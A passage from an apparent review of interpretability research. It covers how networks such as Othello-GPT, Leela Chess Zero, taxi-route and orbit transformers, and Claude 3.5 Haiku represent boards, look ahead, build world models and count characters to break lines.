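The network also uses many specialised neurons to choose legal moves from the board. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty G1 followed in a line by two enemy discs and a friendly one. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 matched 75 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly, with each neuron covering a group of patterns that permit the same move. Removing such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other moves. Removing one in the final layer raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent, so neurons there apparently suppress moves. This may help the network spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, which training on random play rewards.

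A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* objected that an exact algorithm can also look like a bag of heuristics. A program that loops over the board makes many local checks in sequence. If a machine does all the checks at once, an observer sees only many small operations, even though a short description could still generate them all. In circuit complexity, the study of computation by fixed networks of gates, a family of circuits is called uniform if one program can produce the circuit for every input size.

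This objection is strong for the legal-move patterns. Each pattern consists of a square, a direction and a number of discs to trap. There are 168 patterns in each of the four straight directions and 91 in each of the four diagonal ones, or 1,036 in all, and one sentence is enough to specify the complete list. The neurons that match these patterns look like the rules of Othello written out case by case. The objection is weaker for the A4 neuron, because its rule is wrong in some positions and so does not follow from a correct rule for flipping discs.

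*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes candidate flipping rules with a similarly regular form, in which a given number of "mine" discs lie in one direction before a "theirs" disc. If neurons for every part of the board followed this form, the explanation would be much shorter than a list of unrelated rules.

Another commenter pointed out that the network can't replay the game move by move. Suppose it finishes the board for move 19 in layer 5. At move 20, only layer 6 or later can read that result, so the network would finish the next board in layer 6 at the earliest and the one after that in layer 7, and it would soon run out of layers. With eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, it has to infer most of the board from partly processed information about earlier moves. Its use of heuristics may therefore reflect the limits of the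 architecture, so it's only weak evidence that training prefers heuristics when a network has room for a step-by-step procedure.

Nanda and colleagues did find that the network linearly represents which discs the last move flipped, a quantity that such a procedure would use. Removing this representation from a flipped square changed the predicted moves in the expected way, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. They called the representation unexpected because the network can't apply the flips one move after another.

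A network can thus represent a clean variable and still compute it by an untidy procedure. The ideal-algorithm view fits what Othello-GPT represents much better than how it computes it. "It tracks the board and then applies the rules" predicts the effects of editing a disc in the network's representation of the board, but not which positions will take the network more layers to resolve.

Even that summary becomes less accurate late in the game, so the part it leaves unexplained follows a pattern. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about move 30, in which the network computed all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these later stages, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, including shortcuts that become useful when few squares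 are empty.

### Looking ahead in chess

Strong chess players think about future moves as well as the current position, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a network does something similar. They studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. They used only the network, which receives one position and gives a probability for every legal move. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

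Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square. Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6, black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and white gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The first of these three moves is good only because of the third.

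For the patching test, the researchers altered each position slightly so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activation for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from this square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37. The third move's destination square therefore carries information that affects Leela's choice of first move.

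Jenner and colleagues found part of the route this information takes. An attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Blocking that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from carrying information away from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. A probe given the first move's destination identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of Leela.

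These results are convincing evidence of look-ahead on these puzzles, but they don't show general search, which would mean comparing several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line, did not work out the full algorithm, and selected positions where look-ahead was likely. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent in the original set, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. A network that had memorised common combinations could also store information about the mating square and use it to choose the sacrifice.

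*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that look-ahead was both more general and more dependent on the type of puzzle than earlier work had shown. Probes found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was close to the limit of what they could detect. The head in layer 12 responded to the same arrangement of destination squares whether it occurred at moves one to three or later in the line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But the head mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square, and more when the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

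Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is some evidence that the network weighs alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. It doesn't show that the network has a procedure that could search any position, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

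*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or runs normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If that is right, a correct account of how Leela looks ahead would still mispredict some of its moves, because other parts of the network can override the result.

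### The claim that heuristics are all there is

The arithmetic heuristics in Llama and the local rules in Othello-GPT suggest that heuristics might explain the computation of neural networks more generally. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that a network's computation consists of heuristics feeding into one another, and defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. On this view, networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The post accepts that a network may plan or search, but holds that it would do so using heuristics. It guesses that one run of a language model might involve between a thousand and a million of them. It also suggests, with less confidence, that learning and combining more heuristics could be enough to produce human-level AI.

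The post concedes that a large enough bag of heuristics can imitate any computation, so some versions of the claim could never be false. It also warns that the evidence is skewed, because researchers can find simple rules more easily than complex structures. Its main defence is that people should be able to understand a breakdown into heuristics, which researchers can test.

One commenter replied that this doesn't follow from the definition, since a description of a computer as billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy to understand. He suggested limits that would give the claim content, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones and influence fewer than five later ones. The author wanted to gather more evidence before committing to such limits, and expected the heuristics to be easier to understand than the original network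 in any case.

A second objection in the comments cited tests in which GPT-4 decodes text whose letters have all been shifted by the same number of places in the alphabet. The model does unusually well on shifts of 13, which are common online, and memorised rules would explain this. But it also does better on short shifts than on long ones, which suggests that it moves through the alphabet step by step and makes more errors the further it goes. The post's author replied that a set of heuristics, each moving a letter by one place, could produce the same result if the network can chain only a limited number of them.

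That answer may be correct, but it makes the claim much weaker. A rule that moves any letter one place, applied as often as necessary, is a short algorithm. If such a procedure counts as a bag of heuristics, then so does the Clock, whose multiplications and sums are also simple functions. The claim is definite only if each heuristic has a limited range and no short rule generates the whole set. In that form it is false for the networks that add modulo 113, which one short formula describes. It may be true of the way Othello-GPT computes who owns each disc. The experiments on Leela don't yet show whether it is true of that network.

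## Street maps and planetary orbits

In the Othello and chess studies, researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network and edited it. Researchers can also judge a network by its outputs alone. If it has learned the rules of its world, it should handle any situation those rules allow. Vafa, Chen and colleagues took this approach in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), testing networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map. In 2026 another team examined the inside of one of these networks and found a good map there.

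### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained three transformers to predict the next move in sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and the moves between them as compass directions. One learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks.

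All three networks did well by the usual measures. The next move they ranked highest was legal almost every time, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

However, a legal next move can be weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

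### Two tests on a three-junction map

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. A small invented map shows how their two tests work. A one-way street runs east from junction A to junction B, and a two-way street joins B to junction C, further east. Another one-way street runs south from C and curves back to A. The only legal move at A or B is east, while at C a driver can go west or south.

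The compression test compares histories that reach the same junction. Starting from A, "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so the same continuations are legal after both. A network accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1 per cent. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one history and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. A single rejection counted as a failure, such as accepting "east, south" after the short history but not after the long one.

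The distinction test compares histories that reach different junctions. Junctions A and B allow the same next moves but differ over two moves, because "east, west" and "east, south" are legal from B and not from A. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces. If it accepts only "east, south" from B, and neither continuation from A, its recall is 1/2. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. If the network also accepts "east, east" from B but not from A, when the reverse is true, its precision is also 1/2. A network that treated A and B as the same junction would always make a legal next move there, but its recall would be zero.

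In the detour experiment, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and counted how many routes were still valid. The table gives the results when they replaced half of the moves. A perfect map would score 1 on every test.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
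| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

Replacing 1 per cent of the first network's moves reduced its share of valid routes to 69 per cent. The random-walk network was much more robust, but its share fell to 51 per cent when the researchers replaced three quarters of its moves with the legal move it assigned the lowest probability. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored at least 0.98 on all of these tests, so networks can pass them.

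Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that passed over others. To check whether a correct map with occasional slips could produce this, they took correct routes and introduced random errors at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one. The ideal-algorithm view requires a clean residual, and this control shows that the network doesn't have one, because its errors have a pattern that random slips lack. A wrong map could cause such a pattern, but so could other things.

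### The map inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk network's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. With these averages, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections.

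They then tested whether the network uses these directions. Suppose the taxi is just west of its destination and should go east. The researchers subtract the direction for its real position and add the one for an intersection just south of the destination. If the network uses these directions, its next move should be north. Such edits worked in more than half of the trials for 94 per cent of the intersections they could test.

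The evidence for the streets is good but less complete. When the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection and fed in a legal move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of streets. The network also represents the direction of the destination. Removing this "goal compass" left its moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

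Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to superposition. The network packs directions for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so they overlap. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, but half of those used to draw the map started at least 32 moves away. Late in a ride that is still far from its goal, the signal for the taxi's true position can fade until it is weaker than the signal for another intersection. The network may then output a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, as A and B would on the small map.

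When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These improvements support the explanation, but many failures remain.

The study also casts doubt on what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations identified the correct shared intersection after both histories. When they moved the destination further away without changing the histories, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score may therefore mean that the continuation is difficult rather than that the network has confused the two histories.

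The illegal moves are just as bad for a passenger whatever causes them. Vafa and colleagues defined recovery of the map by the sequences a network produces, so a network that has a good map but tracks its position unreliably does not count as having recovered it. Their tests have advantages over inspecting the network's internals. Outputs reflect every part of the network, including parts that nobody has thought to look for, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a mapping between activations and variables. The tests also work on models whose weights are private, such as GPT-4, which solved every seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues set it but scored only 0.21 for compression on the same kind of puzzle.

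Outputs alone could not show whether the errors came from the network's map or from its tracking of position, and the right fix depends on which it is. For the random-walk network, training on long rides is more likely to help than covering the streets better. Although this network does contain a map, "a map plus noise" describes it poorly, because its errors cluster on long rides and between similar intersections.

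### Training data, size and objective

The good map seems to come from training on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the position with 90 per cent accuracy at only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and at 17.1 per cent in the one trained on noisy shortest routes. For these two networks, inspection supports the same conclusion as their behaviour. Shortest routes contain no detours, so those networks had little training in recovering from one, and part of the explanation is historical (see the section on two networks that draw the same picture).

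A larger network does not necessarily handle detours better. A narrower random-walk network, with 384 activations per position instead of 1,600, completed 77.5 per cent of rides with detours, against 63.1 per cent for the larger one. Changing what the network has to predict may help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks which also learned to predict their own next internal state produced a map closer to the real one. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, this objective clearly improved the representation of streets but raised success with detours by only one percentage point. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that networks trained on shortest routes had better compression and were more robust to rare detours when they had to predict several moves at once.

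### What a network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a small new task. A few examples don't determine how to treat all other inputs, so the network has to extrapolate. Its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others is its inductive bias.

On the three-junction map, a researcher could label A as 0 and B and C as 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled histories and look at the labels it gives to others. All histories that end at B should get the same label. Over many random labellings, a history that ends at A and one that ends at B should sometimes get different labels. Vafa and colleagues measured both properties on Othello, using a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is a perfect score. Their transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same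 label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart.

The second score was low partly because the networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Yet a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one on both measures. The trained transformer was far better at judging which colour had more discs, a new task that depends on the board (96 per cent accuracy against 75), so the scores can miss useful knowledge.

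### The force law

The best-known of these experiments concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Good predictions don't require a theory of gravity, since Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with the force

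F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned Newton's account, a few examples should be enough for it to predict forces.

The researchers first fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. For one sample of predictions, the search returned

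F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)).

The force in this formula doesn't depend on the distance or the second mass, and its largest possible value is less than twice its smallest. Under Newton's law, tripling the distance cuts the force to a ninth. Four other samples each gave a different formula, none of them close to Newton's. With a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

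Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the search always returns a formula. If the network's predictions follow no simple formula, the search will return different meaningless formulas for different samples. The experiment does show that the network did not use Newton's law to extrapolate.

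The task is also harder than the simple predictor's because a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass, so m₁ can't be inferred from the path. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our solar system, they had rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. That force weakens far too quickly with distance. Going from 10 to 20 units divides it by about 22,000 instead of 4.

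Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Yet such models can state Newton's law when asked, so poor extrapolation doesn't prove that a system lacks the law, because it may only have failed to apply it.

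### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. In the network they released, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's vector had an R² of only about 0.86. Newton's law depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately without accurate positions. When Liu and colleagues tested networks with 7,000 intervals, adding data brought diminishing returns, so scale alone is unlikely to fix the problem. Reducing the number of intervals to 128 helped dramatically.

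Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on plain coordinates, with noise added so that small errors would not build up. What these networks represented depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

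The reason is probably that over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 · current position − previous position + Δt² · acceleration.

To predict the next position from two earlier ones, the network has to work out only the acceleration, which is the sun's pull per unit of mass. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse also predicted the orbits more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

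A network that fits an ellipse can fail a test for Newton's law and still be consistent with the ideal-algorithm view, because fitting an ellipse is a short, exact procedure. These behavioural tests compare a network with one theory, and if that theory is wrong, they reveal little about what the network does. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, but probes don't show that the network uses the force. Their task was also easier, because every system had the same sun and the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Fine-tuning the two-position network on a new task about forces would show whether it can reuse what the probes found.

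### Learning speed as a definition

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, goes further and proposes that how quickly a network learns other tasks determines which algorithm it implements. His example is a network that has learned to output 2x + 2. It might double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the sum. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they need different changes for new tasks:

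| New task | Starting from 2·x + 2 | Starting from 2·(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | one change, to 4·x + 2 | two changes, to 4·(x + 0.5) |
| 4x + 4 | two changes, to 4·x + 4 | one change, to 4·(x + 1) |

A network that learns 4x + 2 faster therefore implements the first algorithm, and one that learns 4x + 4 faster implements the second. On this definition, the orbit network would implement Newton's law only if it learned tasks based on forces especially quickly.

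Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tried this on 100 small networks with six pairs of new tasks. They assigned a network an algorithm if it learned the predicted task faster in at least five pairs. Thirteen networks were assigned 2·x + 2, 54 were assigned 2·(x + 1), and 33 fitted neither. Chance would have produced about 22 assignments instead of 67. Probes could not distinguish the two groups, because 2x and x + 1 are both simple functions of the input and could be read perfectly from every hidden layer. Comparing activations and weights did not reliably separate the groups either. The researchers also tried to predict the algorithm from a network's 101 weights and constants, but they had only 80 networks to learn from, so a better method might succeed.

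Their most revealing case is a tiny handmade network that multiplies its input by one weight and adds another, with both weights equal to 2. Anyone who inspected it would call it 2·x + 2, and under ordinary training it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. When the training method also penalised differences between the weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster, presumably because that task keeps the two weights equal. By Morrison's definition, the network now implements a different algorithm, although its starting weights and calculation are the same. Morrison accepts that a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule, but the definition gives the wrong answer here if the question is what the present weights compute.

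Learning speed is more convincing as a measure of which changes a solution makes easy under a particular training method. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning results also depend on how the model is trained. Their Othello transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.36 after fine-tuning on 10 examples and 0.85 after 500. If the method is held fixed, such measurements could still help where patching can't, as in choosing between Alice's and Bob's readings of the XOR network. The two students would first have to agree on new tasks that need fewer changes under one reading than under the other.

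## How a language model decides when to break a line

In the arithmetic studies, language models received numbers as tokens and represented them on helices and circles. In other tasks, such as breaking lines, a model has to work out the numbers itself. Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, and a model that continues such text has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, largely in terms of curves and rotations.

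### Counting characters from tokens

One prompt has lines of up to 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, so eight are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which needs only five characters and would fit.

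A language model receives text as a list of tokens without their lengths, so to predict a line break it has to work out how much of the line it has used, how wide the lines are and how long the next word will be. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks reliably at every width.

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting by estimating how many characters the line has so far. One head attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then gradually shifts its attention to recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the break at all, the line must have about eight tokens, or 40 characters at roughly five per token. The head adjusts this estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads make the same kind of estimate over different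 distances, and the model adds the estimates together. The sum from the five most important heads in the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across two layers reached 0.97.

### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. Researchers call such a curve a manifold, meaning a line or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies smoothly.

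To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers removed those six dimensions from the activations. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum", even when they replaced only the six dimensions.

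A linear probe could recover the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but placing the counts along a straight line would put neighbouring values too close together, as it did with GPT-J's numbers. Spreading them out along the line would require very large activations, which don't help much because a transformer repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard size. A curve can keep every count at a similar distance from the centre and still leave room between neighbours.

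Suppose a model represents the character count using two circles of radius 1, which take up four dimensions. Each extra character moves the count 1.2 degrees around the first circle and 12 degrees around the second. Neighbouring counts are then 0.21 apart, and every point is 1.41 from the centre. A straight line that stays within that distance of the centre can be at most 2.83 long, so 150 evenly spaced counts on it would be 0.019 apart, one-eleventh of the spacing on the circles.

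Because the second circle repeats every 30 characters, counts that differ by 30 are only 0.62 apart on the curve, while counts that differ by 15 are 2.02 apart. In this example, 42 is therefore closer to 72 than to 57. Claude's curve has a similar pattern, in which the similarity between counts falls as the difference between them grows, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation that packed 100 points into six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. The pattern seems to be a side effect of fitting many values into few dimensions.

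### Rotating one curve against another

The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, in the activations for the line-break tokens. It has to compare the count with this width. An attention head can do this because it uses its weights to transform the activations at two positions, then multiplies the results to get a score. The higher the score, the more the head attends to the earlier position.

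Before this transformation, the two curves match best where count and width are equal, but the cosine similarity there is only about 0.25 (1 would mean that the vectors point the same way). Some heads, called boundary heads, rotate the curves so that the similarity is close to 1 where the count is slightly below the width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

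A single circle is enough to show how the rotation works. Let each character take up 6 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 252 degrees and a width of 50 is at 300. A head rotates the count forward by 30 degrees, the equivalent of five characters, which moves it to 282 degrees. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products gives

0.208 · 0.500 + (−0.978) · (−0.866) = 0.95.

The general formula is

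score = cos(6° · (width − count − 5)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 50 characters wide. One head is not enough, though, because the score is also 0.95 when two characters remain. A second head that rotates the count by 60 degrees distinguishes the two cases:

| Characters remaining | Head with 30° rotation | Head with 60° rotation |
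|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 35 | −1.00 | −0.87 |

This circle repeats after 60 characters, so longer lines need the extra dimensions of the real curve.

If the character count and the line width were represented as positions on a straight line, the comparison would fail. The head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product does not peak when the two are close. A full line of width 50 would score 2,500, less than the 3,000 for a line of width 100 with only 30 characters used.

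Claude 3.5 Haiku uses boundary heads in sets of about three, each with a different rotation. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the three heads' outputs separates all the values. That sum traces a new curve as the number of remaining characters changes, and two dimensions capture 92 per cent of its variation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the value on this curve in the "aluminum" prompt, the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly.

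### A straight cut at the end

In the last step, the model compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. About nine tenths of the way through its layers, it represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. On a plot with characters remaining on one axis and word length on the other, "aluminum" is at (8, 10) and "tin" is at (8, 5). The diagonal where the two values are equal separates words that fit from words that don't, so the model can decide using a weighted sum.

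Gurnee and colleagues derived such a cut from average activations and tested it on real text. It ranked a place where the line should break above one where it should not 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word rather than from the cut. The researchers did not work out how the model handles words made of several tokens, or how it determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

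### Ten features or one curve

The same mechanism can also be described as a set of separate features. Gurnee and colleagues found these features first, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder (see the section on single neurons). Ten features track the character count, each over its own range. At "called", for example, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 are both active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The researchers rebuilt the curve from these ten features and got a close match, with slight kinks.

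The features explain a single prediction briefly, such as "the count is around 45, the previous line had around 50 characters, so the edge is near", but they take longer to describe the general rule. If ten features tracked the count and ten more tracked the width, a full description of one boundary head could need up to 100 connections between them. A single rotation replaces that list. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax".

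The geometric description is short only once someone knows which quantity to plot. The researchers had tried using only probes and patching, but failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, including a mixture of position and line width. They also have no curve for the part of the model that chooses "aluminum", so they describe that part with features. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until tests on artificial text showed how their roles differed. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication in openly available models, similarly reports that automatically generated labels often miss what such features do in counting.

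In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) ask whether sparse autoencoders find curves in general. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of features describes the whole curve, with strengths that vary along it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve and rarely overlaps with the others. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group is enough to describe the curve.

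Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as weekdays, colours and years. The usual outcome was dilution, in which reconstructions kept improving as they added features, well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupied. For years, most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. Anyone who read those features one at a time would see a list of rules about digits and could easily miss the curve. The researchers could recover some curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or exclude each other. They also found a curve they had not been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. However, they consider the method an unreliable workaround, and admit that they use the word "manifold" partly in hope, because nobody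 has shown that the shapes meet the mathematical definition.

Claude's ten count features don't capture the curve by these definitions either, since each covers only part of it. But dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same places, so the features are less arbitrary than the diluted ones in Llama.

### Steering along the curve

If a model really uses a curve, moving its activations along the curve should change its behaviour smoothly. The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector, which moves the activations in a straight line instead. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Friday is only 22 per cent of the radius from the centre, on the side of Saturday and Sunday. That point doesn't correspond to Wednesday or any other day.

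*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) compared paths along the curve with straight-line paths. According to seminar slides from CD3 (2026), probability moved steadily through neighbouring values along the curve, but jumped between values that were not neighbours along the straight line. This is better evidence than a plot of the curve because it shows that the order of the points affects later layers, though it doesn't show what those layers do with the points. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that steering can prove a mechanism matters but only generates counterfactuals.

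### Subtraction in another format

The line-break mechanism can be written as a two-line program that subtracts the character count from the line width, then breaks the line if the next word needs more characters than remain. The model has internal states for each of these variables, and editing the count or the characters remaining has the expected effect. Rotating two curves against each other subtracts angles, much as the Clock algorithm adds them, and the Clock is an algorithm even though it uses circles. On this reading, the geometry is how the model represents its numbers, and the ideal-algorithm view still holds.

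The program also applies beyond line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that track how much of a target length remains. They first identified the heads using requests for a sentence of a given length, such as ten words. The same heads do this when the model has to infer the length from earlier examples, such as strings of random characters that are all equally long. In that setting, too, one curve represents the target and another the current position, and the heads align them. Copying activations from the ends of shorter strings made the model end the next string at about the shorter length.

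The program's exact subtraction would be as reliable after 140 characters as after ten. Claude's count features cover wider ranges as the count grows, so its estimates should become less precise in a predictable way. The argument for a different kind of explanation starts from this loss of precision, which the program gives no reason to expect.

Neither description explains some other errors. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried disrupted the prediction much less, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs used in code. These errors are systematic, but the researchers predicted them from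 how the heads behaved on other text, not from the shape of the curve.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise around an ideal curve causes errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations that represent the character count lie near a helix, which accounts for 69 per cent of their variation. The model's line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. The researchers trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without correcting its output. The fit rose to 93 per cent and the average error fell to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely fell, to 12.9. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 but raised the fit to only 73 per cent.

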